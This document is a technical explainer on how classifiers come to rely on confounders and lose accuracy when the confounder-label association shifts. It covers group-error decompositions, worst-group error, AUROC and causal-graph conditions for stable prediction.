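# Keeping a classifier accurate when the link between a confounder and the label changes

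## How a classifier comes to depend on a confounder

A classifier is a program that takes inputs, such as the words of a message or the pixels of a scan, and returns a label, such as "smoker" or "severe disease". Engineers fit it to examples whose labels they already know. It learns patterns in the inputs that are associated with the label, and some of those patterns may come from a third variable, such as the writer's gender or the hospital that took the scan. A variable that is associated with the label and also affects the inputs is called a confounder. A classifier that relies on patterns that come from a confounder can be very accurate on data that resemble its training data and much less accurate on other data, because the association between the confounder and the label often differs between hospitals, years and websites.

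X stands for the inputs, Y for the label and C for the confounder (many papers write Z for C). The joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ gives the probability of each combination of inputs and label in some population. The conditional distribution $P(Y \mid X)$ gives the probability of each label among cases with the same inputs. $P(Y \mid C)$ gives the probability of each label among cases with the same value of the confounder, such as the share of smokers among women.

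Training needs a loss, which is a number for how bad a prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. As the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, the quantity one would like to minimise is the risk, the expected loss over the whole population. Nobody has the whole population, so one minimises the average loss over the n training examples instead:

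$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a classifier. The average loss over the training examples is a sensible stand-in for the risk as long as the classifier is later used on cases from the same distribution. But putting weight on a word lowers this average whether people use the word because they smoke or the word is common among the smokers in the sample only because most of those smokers are women.

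### Smokers on Twitter

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, illustrate the mechanism with an invented task of predicting from a person's tweets whether that person smokes. Because of a quirk in data collection, 90% of the women in the training data smoke, compared with 50% of the men. Gender is the confounder. The classifier's input includes only words, not gender, but women and men use some words at different rates, so training gives positive weight to words typical of women. At test time only 10% of the women smoke, while the men stay at 50%, so the same words now push the classifier towards the wrong answer.

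Suppose there are 100 women and 100 men, and 60 of the women and 20 of the men use a certain word. Within each gender, smokers and non-smokers use it at the same rate. In the training data, 54 of the 60 women who use the word smoke, as do 10 of the 20 men, so 80% of the word's users are smokers, compared with 63% of everybody else. At test time the two figures are 20% and 37%. The word predicts smoking only through its link with gender, so its association with smoking reverses when the link between gender and smoking reverses.

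Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and Landeiro and Culotta write it out for a linear model. Let the true relation be $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 c + \varepsilon$, and let the confounder go along with the input as $c = \delta_0 + \delta_1 x + \tau$. If one leaves c out of the model, the coefficient on x becomes

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2 \delta_1$$

The unwanted part is the product of $\beta_2$, the strength of the link between C and Y, and $\delta_1$, the strength of the link between C and X. For the word above, $\beta_1$ is zero. In the training data, $\beta_2$ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and $\delta_1$ is about 0.42 (women make up 75% of the word's users and 33% of the rest). Their product is about 0.17, which matches the gap between 80% and 63%. At test time $\beta_2$ is −0.4, so the right coefficient would have been −0.17. A confounder therefore does little damage if it barely shows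 in the inputs or is only weakly linked to the label.

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, had already found the pattern in real tweets. They trained classifiers to tell New Yorkers from Los Angeles residents, using a training sample in which 90% of the New Yorkers were men. Plain logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word, gave gender-related words low but nonzero weights. With roughly 22,000 words in the data, low weights can presumably add up. They also counted the words whose weight had one sign in the pooled data and the opposite sign within each gender. Under logistic regression, that count grew quickly as the sampling became extreme. They ran the comparison on three datasets, and in one of them accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the difference between the training and test data grew.

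Relying on a confounder is not always a mistake. If 90% of women still smoked at test time, words typical of women would be good evidence of smoking. *Feature salience* (2026) distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable reliance by whether the links from C to X and from C to Y are natural processes that hold everywhere, as a biological mechanism might be. Its example of a link that doesn't hold everywhere is a photographer who mostly takes pictures of dogs. A classifier that has learnt to recognise the photographer's work does poorly when those pictures are missing from the data, or when the photographer takes as many pictures of cats as of dogs.

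### Where the association comes from, and why it moves

Sometimes C is one of the causes of Y, as age is for many diseases. C and Y can also be correlated without either causing the other. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) name a common cause and selection as two ways this can happen.

Product type can be a common cause of the confounder C and the label. Suppose a classifier predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful, and C is the review's sentiment. If people who buy books write more cheerful reviews and also click "helpful" more readily, sentiment and votes will rise together. If books are rare in the training data and common later, this association will change even though people still read and write reviews the same way.

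Selection occurs when inclusion in the data depends on C and Y, which creates or alters an association between them. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a film dataset restricted to titles with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with high scores within the dataset. The full set of films that a classifier must later rate will include many bad horror films.

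Dive into Deep Learning describes a real case of selection in which a start-up lost a good deal of money. The company wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it asked university students to donate blood for the controls. The two sets of samples would have been easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption as well as in the disease.

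*Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example of a classifier that predicts from a patient's symptoms whether their disease is mild or severe. The task is anti-causal because the label (severity) causes the inputs (symptoms). Race is the confounder because, in this example, it affects both the risk of the disease and the symptoms. Hospital A is the best equipped for severe cases in a mostly white city, so doctors send those cases there, and white patients with severe disease are over-represented in its records. Hospital B is the equivalent hospital in a mostly non-white city, so non-white patients with severe disease are over-represented in its records. A classifier trained at A learns to treat symptoms typical of white patients as a sign of severe disease, but at B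 those symptoms are associated with mild disease.

Selection on both race and severity is not automatically harmful. Let s(c, y) be the probability that a patient with C = c and Y = y ends up in a hospital's records. If s(c, y) is a factor for race multiplied by a factor for severity, then race and severity are no more closely associated in the records than in the population. The association shifts only when the two interact, for instance if hospital A takes its mild cases from a mixed neighbourhood and its severe cases from the whole of a mostly white city. Real referral patterns often do involve this kind of interaction.

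The link between the confounder and the label can also change without any selection. Landeiro and Culotta used speeches from the Canadian Parliament to predict a member's party, with membership of the governing side as the confounder. In the 36th Parliament, all the Liberals belonged to the governing party. By the 39th, the Conservatives governed, and the correlation between being a Liberal and being in government had gone from 1 to −1. Chance can also create an association in the training set that the population lacks, because labels are expensive and training sets are therefore often small.

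### Telling the kinds of shift apart

No classifier can withstand every possible change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nothing in the inputs would reveal the change. Anyone claiming that a classifier is robust therefore has to state what may change and what must stay the same. The standard categories of shift differ in these assumptions, and the table compares them with the shift this report covers. Most of the table's examples follow *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

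| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A model built on younger patients meets older ones, and the same measurements still imply the same risk |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | A disease is more common at one hospital, but looks the same in those who have it |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | A revised treatment protocol changes which outcomes follow from the same patient features |
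| Shift in $P(C, Y)$ | how often each confounder value occurs with each label | $P(X \mid C, Y)$ | Hospital A has many white patients with severe disease, hospital B many non-white ones |

The smoking example shows why the last row needs a name of its own. Between training and test, the share of people who use the word stays at 40%, because the numbers of women and men have not changed. Someone who monitored only how often the word occurs would notice nothing. Yet the share of smokers among its users drops from 80% to 20%, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has moved and this is not covariate shift. It is not label shift either, because the share of smokers who use the word falls from 46% to 27%, and label shift would require that share to stay the same. (The overall share of smokers does change, from 70% to 30%. In their experiments Landeiro and Culotta avoid this complication by holding $P(Y)$ and $P(C)$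 fixed and varying only the tie between them.)

The categories overlap when $P(Y)$ changes but the make-up of each label class, $P(C \mid Y)$, does not, because the shift in $P(C, Y)$ is then only a label shift. People also use the terms loosely. The textbook classes the blood-test story as covariate shift, which seems wrong by its own definition. In the start-up's samples, blood typical of an older man almost always came from someone with the disease, but among real patients it would do so far less often, so $P(Y \mid X)$ was bound to change. With age as C, this is a shift in $P(C, Y)$. The distinction matters in practice because the usual correction for covariate shift reweights the training examples to match the new inputs and assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ is already right.

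### The working assumption

Most of the theory assumes that $P(X \mid C, Y)$ is the same in training and in use. It helps to think in groups, where a group is all the examples that share one value of C and one value of Y. Two binary variables give four groups. At any site s, the distribution that a classifier faces is then a mixture of the same ingredients in different amounts:

$$P_s(X, Y) = \sum_c P(X \mid C = c, Y)\, P_s(C = c, Y)$$

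Only the second factor carries the subscript s. In the hospital example, this means that white patients with severe disease show the same symptoms, with the same frequencies, at A and B, and the same holds for each of the other three groups. Only the number of patients in each group differs. Chaibub Neto and colleagues justify the assumption by treating the effects of race and disease on symptoms as biological and therefore the same at both hospitals, and by attributing the entire shift to selection.

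That is a strong assumption. It fails, for example, if the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, as in a fictional sepsis case that Butler and colleagues describe. A causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which) is the usual tool for judging whether the assumption holds. The assumption makes the problem tractable because B has the same kinds of patients the classifier was trained on, in different proportions. It is then reasonable to ask for a stable predictor, meaning one whose expected loss does not change over a stated set of such shifts.

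### Names for the same problem

In 2016, Landeiro and Culotta described the problem for text classification and proposed a remedy, back-door adjustment, that uses records of C during training. They wrote that they knew of no earlier large-scale study of confounders in text classifiers. Their 2018 paper named the problem "confounding shift" and defined it as a change in $P(Y \mid C)$. Chaibub Neto and colleagues took up the problem in health data in 2020 and described it as a shift in $P(C, Y)$. This definition is slightly broader because $P(C, Y) = P(C)\,P(Y \mid C)$, so it also covers a change in how common each confounder value is. Veitch and colleagues discuss much the same shifts as spurious correlations.

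When the confounder is the source of the data, the shift is called "provenance shift" or "confounding by provenance". In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site at first deliberately samples notes likely to contain such mentions, then switches to its ordinary flow of patients. The classifier has learnt to recognise that site's notes, so it keeps overestimating how likely they are to mention substance abuse. Tan, Sheng and colleagues class provenance shift as a form of confounding shift in Landeiro and Culotta's sense. Butler and colleagues use the similar term "confounder shift" for a different case, in which the distribution of a hidden variable that influences both X and Y changes but the mechanisms linking it to X and Y stay the same.

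## How error depends on the joint distribution of confounder and label

If $P(X \mid C, Y)$ is the same everywhere, a finished classifier f has the same expected loss within a given group wherever people use it. In the hospital example, f is wrong equally often on white patients with severe disease at A and at B. This expected loss is the group error:

$$e(c, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid C = c, Y = y\right]$$

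If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, e(c, y) is just the error rate in the group. Let q(c, y) be the share of each group in the population that the classifier meets. Its risk there is the average of the group errors, weighted by those shares:

$$R_q(f) = \sum_{c, y} q(c, y)\, e(c, y)$$

*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) bases its stability proof on this decomposition. Training determines the four values of e, and the population determines the four values of q. The risk is linear in q, so if one hospital's mix of patients lies halfway between those of two others, its risk does too. One can also measure the four group errors once, on held-out data from the training site, and use them to calculate the risk for any other mix.

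This only works if every group occurs in the data. The speeches from the 36th Canadian Parliament include none by opposition Liberals, a group that appears later, so they can't be used to train a classifier on that group or measure its errors there. Makar and D'Amour assume that the training data include every combination of C and Y that can appear later, which rules out such cases.

### Choosing between two signals

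Suppose that the confounder C and the label Y each take the values 0 and 1 equally often and agree in 90% of the training data. The inputs contain two signals, which make their mistakes independently. Signal A matches Y 80% of the time, whatever C is, and signal B matches C 95% of the time, whatever Y is. The figure for B is realistic, since Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, predicted patients' sex from chest X-rays with over 95% accuracy using logistic regression on features from a pretrained network.

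A classifier that follows A has an error rate of 20% in all four groups. One that follows B has an error rate of 5% in the two groups where C and Y agree and 95% in the two where they disagree. If r is the rate of agreement, the overall error from following B is

$$0.05\,r + 0.95\,(1 - r) = 0.95 - 0.9\,r$$

| Agreement between C and Y | Error when following B | Error when following A |
|---|---|---|
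| 90% (training) | 14% | 20% |
| 83.3% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 86% | 20% |

B predicts the label Y better than A only when the confounder C agrees with Y more than 5/6 of the time. More generally, if A matches Y with probability a and B matches C with probability b (where b is above one half), A and B are equally accurate when the agreement rate is $(a + b - 1)/(2b - 1)$. This rate is above 1 whenever b is smaller than a, so B can never be more accurate than A if it tracks the confounder less reliably than A tracks the label.

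For the training distribution, the best classifier with access to both signals always predicts the label that B indicates. Suppose A is 1 and B is 0. Cases with Y = 1 produce that combination with probability 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112, and cases with Y = 0 produce it with probability 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.172, so the better guess is Y = 0, with a probability of about 61%. By symmetry, following B is also better when the values are swapped. Signal A changes the classifier's confidence, which is 96% when the signals agree, but not its prediction. More training data would not help, because following B is already optimal for the training distribution. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove more generally that a classifier can minimise the true risk in training, with nearly perfect performance there, and still fail on another mix of the same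 groups.

Makar and D'Amour produced this situation with real chest X-rays. They took 21,232 studies from a public collection, all of patients who either had pneumonia or had no abnormal finding. They then removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They tested on six mixes that set both shares to the same value, between 10% and 95%, and kept the share of pneumonia cases at 30%. Of the four methods they compared, an ordinary neural network did best on the training mix, but its performance deteriorated quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed.

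Veitch and colleagues found the same with Amazon reviews, using a balanced design very close to the two-signal example. Sentiment was the confounder, and it agreed with the label in 30% of the training data. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell sharply as agreement in the test data rose. When the label was whether readers found a review helpful, the classifier did worse than chance at 80% agreement. It must have learnt to use sentiment to do that badly on a balanced test.

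### How much stability is enough

The condition a stable predictor must meet depends on how large the set of shifts is. For binary C and Y, the conditions are as follows.

| What may change | When the risk stays constant |
|---|---|
| Anything in $P(C, Y)$ | All four group errors are equal |
| $P(C \mid Y)$, with $P(Y)$ fixed | $e(0,0) = e(1,0)$ and $e(0,1) = e(1,1)$ |
| Only the association, with $P(C)$ and $P(Y)$ both fixed | $e(0,0) + e(1,1) = e(0,1) + e(1,0)$ |

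Under unrestricted shifts, the risk is the same for every population only if all four group errors are equal, because a population could consist of a single group, and its risk would then be that group's error. This requirement is strict, since the classifier must be wrong as often on the sick as on the healthy. Few people would want that from a screening test, where missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm.

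Most of the theory therefore holds $P(Y)$ fixed. Veitch and colleagues do so because a change in $P(Y)$ alters the risk even when nothing is confounded. A test that misses 30% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy will make more mistakes as the disease becomes more common, and no confounder is to blame. With $P(Y)$ fixed, the risk becomes

$$R_q(f) = \sum_y P(y) \sum_c q(c \mid y)\, e(c, y)$$

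If every case with label y moves from C = 0 to C = 1, the risk changes by $P(y)\,[e(1, y) - e(0, y)]$. This change is zero only if the error for label y is the same at both values of C, though the error may still differ between labels.

One way to guarantee equal errors within each label is to make f(X) independent of C given Y. This means that among cases with the same label, the predictions have the same distribution whatever the value of C. The loss depends only on the prediction and the label, so its average is then also the same for each value of C. Makar and D'Amour prove the result for anti-causal tasks, and Yi and colleagues prove it without a causal graph, from the assumptions that $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid C, Y)$ stay fixed. The condition already had a name in research on fairness, where people call it separation. (Whether it is the right condition to aim for in a given task is a question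 for the causal graph.)

Independence is sufficient for stable error but, as Yi and colleagues note, not necessary. If the classifier returns only a 0 or a 1, the error rate in a group fixes the distribution of predictions there, so equal error rates within each label are equivalent to independence. This isn't true if the classifier returns a probability. Suppose that, among cases with Y = 1, it gives 90% of those with C = 0 a probability of 0.6 and the rest 0.4, and gives 90% of those with C = 1 a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, both groups have an error rate of 10%. But the average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, is about 0.55 for C = 0 and 0.33 for C = 1. A change in $P(C \mid Y)$ would therefore change the log loss on these cases but not the error rate, so anyone claiming that a classifier is stable has to specify the loss.

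Real classifiers never meet these equalities exactly, but it is possible to bound how much their risk changes with the mix of groups. For each label, Yi and colleagues take the largest difference in group error between two values of C, then average these differences using $P(Y)$ as weights. With $P(Y)$ fixed, the risks on any two mixes differ by at most this average. For a given classifier, the difference reaches this bound when one mix has all the cases of each label in the group with the lowest error and the other has them all in the group with the highest. One can estimate the bound from training-site data alone, although the precision depends on the size of the smallest group.

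Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to tell blond hair from other hair, with sex as the confounder. It was right 95.9% of the time on average. The error rates for the two sexes were 3.5% and 0.4% for one hair colour, and 13.5% and 59.7% for the other. If both hair colours were equally common, the overall error could therefore be anywhere between 7% and 32%, depending only on the proportion of each sex within each hair colour.

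The weakest condition in the table applies when $P(C)$ and $P(Y)$ are both fixed. With binary variables, only one number can then change. Adding a share t of the population to the group (1, 1) means taking t from (1, 0) and from (0, 1) and adding t to (0, 0), or else the totals would not come out right. The risk changes by

$$t\,\left[e(0,0) + e(1,1) - e(0,1) - e(1,0)\right]$$

A classifier can have the same error at every level of agreement between the confounder C and the label Y, yet be less accurate for one value of C. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of cases with C = 0 and Y = 0, 20% with C = 1 and Y = 0, 30% with C = 0 and Y = 1, and 40% with C = 1 and Y = 1. For either label, its error is ten percentage points higher when C = 1. If both variables are balanced, its overall error is 25% at every level of agreement between them. If C = 1 in 90% of the cases in each label class and the labels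 stay balanced, its overall error rises to 29%.

Landeiro and Culotta's tests fix the marginal distributions of both the confounder and the label. Constant error in such a test shows that one equation holds, but for error to stay constant when only $P(Y)$ is fixed, two equations must hold.

### The worst mix of groups

The risk under q is an average of the group errors weighted by q, so it is highest when q puts all its weight on the group with the largest error. The highest risk over every possible q is therefore the worst-group error. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this to justify training on the worst group's loss instead of the average loss.

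They also measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy in ordinary training. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a standard network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and the confounder is the presence of words such as "never". The figures there were 82.5% and 65.7%.

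Average accuracy can hide such failures because the groups can be tiny. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, only 56 show waterbirds on land. Misclassifying every image in a group that rare would lower average accuracy by just over one percentage point. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of training examples correctly even in the worst group, so group errors have to be measured on held-out data to reveal the problem.

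The worst-group error is pessimistic because it describes a population made up entirely of one group, such as waterbirds on land. If we assume that $P(Y)$ stays fixed, the worst-case error can be lower. It is then the average of the larger group error within each label, weighted by $P(Y)$. For Sun and colleagues' hair-colour classifier, with balanced labels, this gives the 32% above instead of 59.7%. For a classifier that follows signal B, the two figures are the same, because each label has a group with an error of 95%.

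### Why AUROC behaves differently

Makar and D'Amour plotted their X-ray results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Because it compares cases in pairs, it is not an average of group errors. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write it as a sum over pairs of groups:

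$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} P(C = a \mid Y = 1)\; P(C = b \mid Y = 0)\; A(a, b)$$

A(a, b) is the probability that a positive case with C = a scores above a negative case with C = b. In the X-ray training data, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. So 81% of the pairs of one sick and one healthy patient consist of a sick woman and a healthy man, and a network can rank those correctly by recognising sex. If both proportions fall to 10%, 81% of the pairs consist of a sick man and a healthy woman, and recognising sex gives the wrong order. In both cases, only 18% of the pairs are the same sex.

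Results within each group can look fine even when this happens. Kallus and Zhou fitted a score to COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in the United States, in which higher scores meant a person was less likely to reoffend. The score ranked people about equally well within each race, with an AUROC of 0.737 for Black people and 0.701 for white people. Across races, it ranked a white person who did not reoffend above a Black person who did with probability 0.813, but a Black person who did not reoffend above a white person who did with probability 0.604. With these four numbers, the formula gives an overall AUROC of 0.79 if 90% of the non-reoffenders and 10% of the reoffenders are white, and 0.63 if those two shares are swapped, even though the four numbers stay the same.

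AUROC does not depend on $P(Y)$, which is convenient, since both weights are conditional on the label. It is also constant whenever f(X) is independent of C given Y, because all the A(a, b) are then equal. Equal error rates at a single cut-off do not guarantee this. A perfect AUROC is also stable because, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) notes, an overall AUROC of 1 requires every term to be 1. The drawback is that the weights are products, so AUROC generally changes nonlinearly when the link between C and Y changes for both labels at once. Its value at a third site therefore cannot be found by linear interpolation between two others.

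*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives a small example with six cases in two clusters. The overall AUROC is 0.889, but it is 0.5 within one cluster and 1 within the other. The average of these two figures, weighted by the number of pairs in each cluster, is 0.75 instead of 0.889 because it leaves out the five of the nine pairs that compare a case from one cluster with a case from the other. The paper contrasts AUROC with log loss and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label), which are both averages over cases. The group-error formula therefore applies to both.

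### Stable but useless

A classifier that answers "healthy" to every X-ray has a stable error rate as long as $P(Y)$ is fixed. Its predictions are constant, so they are independent of $C$ given $Y$. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, it is wrong 30% of the time, regardless of how men and women are divided between the sick and the healthy. A coin toss is stable under any shift in $P(C, Y)$, including one that changes $P(Y)$, because its expected error is 50% in all four groups.

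Veitch and colleagues trained a classifier on MultiNLI with a penalty for dependence between its predictions and C. A moderate penalty considerably improved accuracy in the worst group, but too strong a penalty made the classifier give the same answer to every input, and worst-group accuracy dropped to zero. A small gap between groups should therefore be interpreted together with the size of the errors.

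Makar and D'Amour point out that the most accurate predictor for the training distribution does not in general satisfy separation, so requiring separation usually lowers accuracy on that distribution. In the two-signal example, it raises the error from 14% to 20%. The stable classifier is not always the most accurate on other distributions either. When C and Y agree only 10% of the time, predicting the opposite of B is wrong in 14% of cases. Someone who knew the new rate of agreement could use that rule instead, which is the idea behind methods that adapt to the new distribution.

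Without that knowledge, the choice between A and B depends on the expected agreement. Because the error is linear in r, the total number of mistakes depends only on the average agreement across the places of use. If a hospital group sends equal numbers of patients from two sites, one with 95% agreement and one with 60%, the average is 77.5%. This is below 5/6, so following A produces fewer mistakes overall, even though B would be better at the first site.

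## Using a causal graph to choose the right invariance

If $P(X \mid C, Y)$ and $P(Y)$ stay fixed, making a classifier's predictions independent of C within each label keeps its error stable. In some tasks $P(X \mid C, Y)$ changes, and a different condition is right. One can't tell from the data alone which kind of task one has, because a process in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X can produce the same joint distribution. One also has to know what causes what, and a causal graph is a way to write this knowledge down and work out what follows from it.

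### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from two inputs: whether patients have chest pain and whether they take aspirin. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes lung cancer, and because it also causes heart disease, doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The records don't say who smokes. The graph has four arrows:

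$$\text{cancer} \leftarrow \text{smoking} \rightarrow \text{aspirin} \rightarrow \text{pain} \leftarrow \text{cancer}$$

Two variables can be associated through any path between them, whichever way its arrows point. Whether a path carries an association depends on the variables between its two ends.

- In a chain, such as smoking → cancer → pain, the path is open. Conditioning on the middle variable, which means comparing only cases with the same value of it, closes the path.
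- A common cause, as in cancer ← smoking → aspirin, also leaves the path open. Aspirin users have more lung cancer, although aspirin doesn't cause it. Among smokers alone this association disappears.
- A collider is a variable at which two arrows meet, as in cancer → pain ← aspirin. The path is closed to begin with, and conditioning on the collider opens it.

Conditioning on a collider can create an association between two unrelated variables. Suppose a ward admits only people who have pneumonia or a broken leg, and the two are unrelated in the population. Any patient on the ward without a broken leg must have pneumonia, so the two conditions are associated on the ward. Admission is the collider, and studying only admitted patients conditions on it. Selecting on C and Y creates an association between them in the same way.

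The general rule is called d-separation. Given a set of variables to condition on, a path is closed if the set includes a variable that is not a collider on that path. A path is also closed if it contains a collider and the set includes neither that collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed, and they are then independent given the set in every distribution that fits the graph.

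### Marking what can change

The procedure is to mark the parts of the causal graph that may differ between places of use, then look for a predictor that does not depend on them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* distinguishes differences caused by dataset shift, which comes from outside factors such as different patient cohorts or inconsistent scanning, from those caused by sample selection.

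A selection diagram is a causal graph with an extra node pointing into each variable whose mechanism may change. A variable's mechanism is the process that produces it from its direct causes. Despite the name, the extra nodes mark any kind of change, not only selection into a dataset. In the lung-cancer example, cancer and aspirin have the same effects on pain at every hospital, but hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so the extra node points into aspirin. A predictor is stable if the label is d-separated from the extra nodes given the predictor's inputs.

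Unfortunately, this check rules out every input here. Aspirin is a collider on the path cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← policy, so using aspirin as an input opens the path. Using chest pain also opens it, because pain is an effect of aspirin. If we can only choose which inputs to keep, the only stable choice is to keep none and give every patient the average risk.

### Splitting the inputs

A graph with one node per word or pixel would be hopeless to draw. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by splitting X into three parts according to their causal relations with C and Y, without having to say what each part is:

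- $X_C^{\perp}$ is the part that C does not affect.
- $X_Y^{\perp}$ is the part that C may affect but that has no causal link with Y.
- $X_{Y \wedge C}$ is the part with causal links to both.

If a classifier predicts a review's helpfulness votes from its text, and C is the review's sentiment, the topic might belong to $X_C^{\perp}$ and a cheerful adjective to $X_Y^{\perp}$. Enthusiastic reviewers may also write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. That extra detail belongs to $X_{Y \wedge C}$.

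Let X(c) be the inputs that a case would have had if C had been c and all else equal. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(c)) = f(X(c′)) for all values c and c′. Equivalently, f depends only on $X_C^{\perp}$. We can't check this directly because we never observe the same review written in two moods. But d-separation gives conditions on $X_C^{\perp}$, listed in Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 3.2, that every counterfactually invariant predictor must also satisfy, and ordinary data can show when a predictor violates them.

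| Task | Why C and Y are associated | Condition | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Common cause or selection | f(X) independent of C given Y | None |
| Causal-direction | Common cause, no selection | f(X) independent of C | None |
| Causal-direction | Selection, no common cause | f(X) independent of C given Y | The association is purely spurious |

In an anti-causal task, the only arrow into $X_C^{\perp}$ comes from Y. Every path from C to $X_C^{\perp}$ therefore goes through Y, and conditioning on Y closes it. This holds whether C and Y share a common cause, are linked by selection, or C causes Y. In Chaibub Neto and colleagues' hospital example, race affects the risk of disease, but comparing patients with equally severe disease still closes the path from race to disease to symptoms.

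In a causal-direction task, the arrow runs from $X_C^{\perp}$ to Y instead. If C and Y share a common cause U, the path is C ← U → Y ← $X_C^{\perp}$. Y is a collider, so the path is closed unless we condition on Y. Predictions based on $X_C^{\perp}$ are therefore independent of C overall, but generally not within each label.

When a causal-direction task involves selection, the invariance must again be conditional on Y. The path is C → inclusion ← Y ← $X_C^{\perp}$. The data contain only selected examples, which opens the path at "inclusion", and conditioning on Y closes it again. But conditioning on Y would also open a path through $X_{Y \wedge C}$ if that part influences Y. The theorem therefore requires the association to be purely spurious, which means that given C and $X_C^{\perp}$, the rest of X adds no information about Y. If a causal-direction task has both a common cause and selection,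 the graph implies neither the conditional nor the unconditional form, because conditioning on Y opens the path through the common cause and not conditioning on it leaves the path through selection open.

Fairness researchers call independence of f(X) and C demographic parity, and usually present it as a rival to separation (also called equalized odds). Veitch and colleagues' result gives a reason to prefer one over the other for a given task, although they leave open whether it is a good ethical reason.

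### Why the direction matters

Selection that depends only on C and Y leaves $P(X \mid C, Y)$ unchanged whichever way the arrow between X and Y points, because all cases with the same C and Y are equally likely to be included. A change in the distribution of a common cause U also leaves it unchanged in an anti-causal task, where C and Y are the only direct causes of X and U has no further influence on X once both are known. In a causal-direction task, conditioning on Y opens the path between U and X, so $P(X \mid C, Y)$ changes with the distribution of U.

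An invented version of the review task shows how much this can matter. Half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment. Half are for products with generous buyers, who click "helpful" readily. In training, these products receive 90% of the cheerful reviews and 10% of the gloomy ones. Later, the two shares swap. A short review of a product with stingy buyers has a 10% chance of counting as helpful. Detail and generous buyers each add 40 percentage points. $P(Y)$ is 50% both in training and later.

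Consider a classifier that labels detailed reviews helpful and short ones unhelpful. It ignores sentiment completely.

| | Training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 30% | 30% |
| Cheerful and helpful | 35% | 21% |
| Cheerful and unhelpful | 21% | 35% |
| Gloomy and helpful | 21% | 35% |
| Gloomy and unhelpful | 35% | 21% |

The overall error stays the same, but the error in each of the four groups changes. In training, a cheerful review labeled helpful may just have had generous readers, so it is often short. Later, such a review has mostly stingy readers, so it has usually earned its votes by being detailed.

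So the group-error formula fails here. Reweighting the training group errors for the later mix, in which sentiment and helpfulness agree 34% of the time instead of 66%, gives a predicted overall error of 25%. The conditional form of independence fails as well. Among helpful reviews in the training data, this classifier labels 65% of the cheerful ones and 79% of the gloomy ones as helpful. Requiring equal rates would force it either to ignore detail or to start using sentiment.

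Veitch and colleagues found that the wrong condition does harm in practice too. They trained text classifiers with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In an anti-causal task with an artificial confounder, they attached a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the", and the choice of suffix depended on C. Swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases under the conditional penalty. Under the marginal penalty, which enforces independence without conditioning on Y, the best figure was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty hurt accuracy. In another anti-causal task, which was to predict whether a product had the category tag "Clothing" from its review, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it had been with no penalty. On MultiNLI it did nothing for the worst group. (MultiNLI is anti-causal because annotators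 wrote the sentences to fit a label.)

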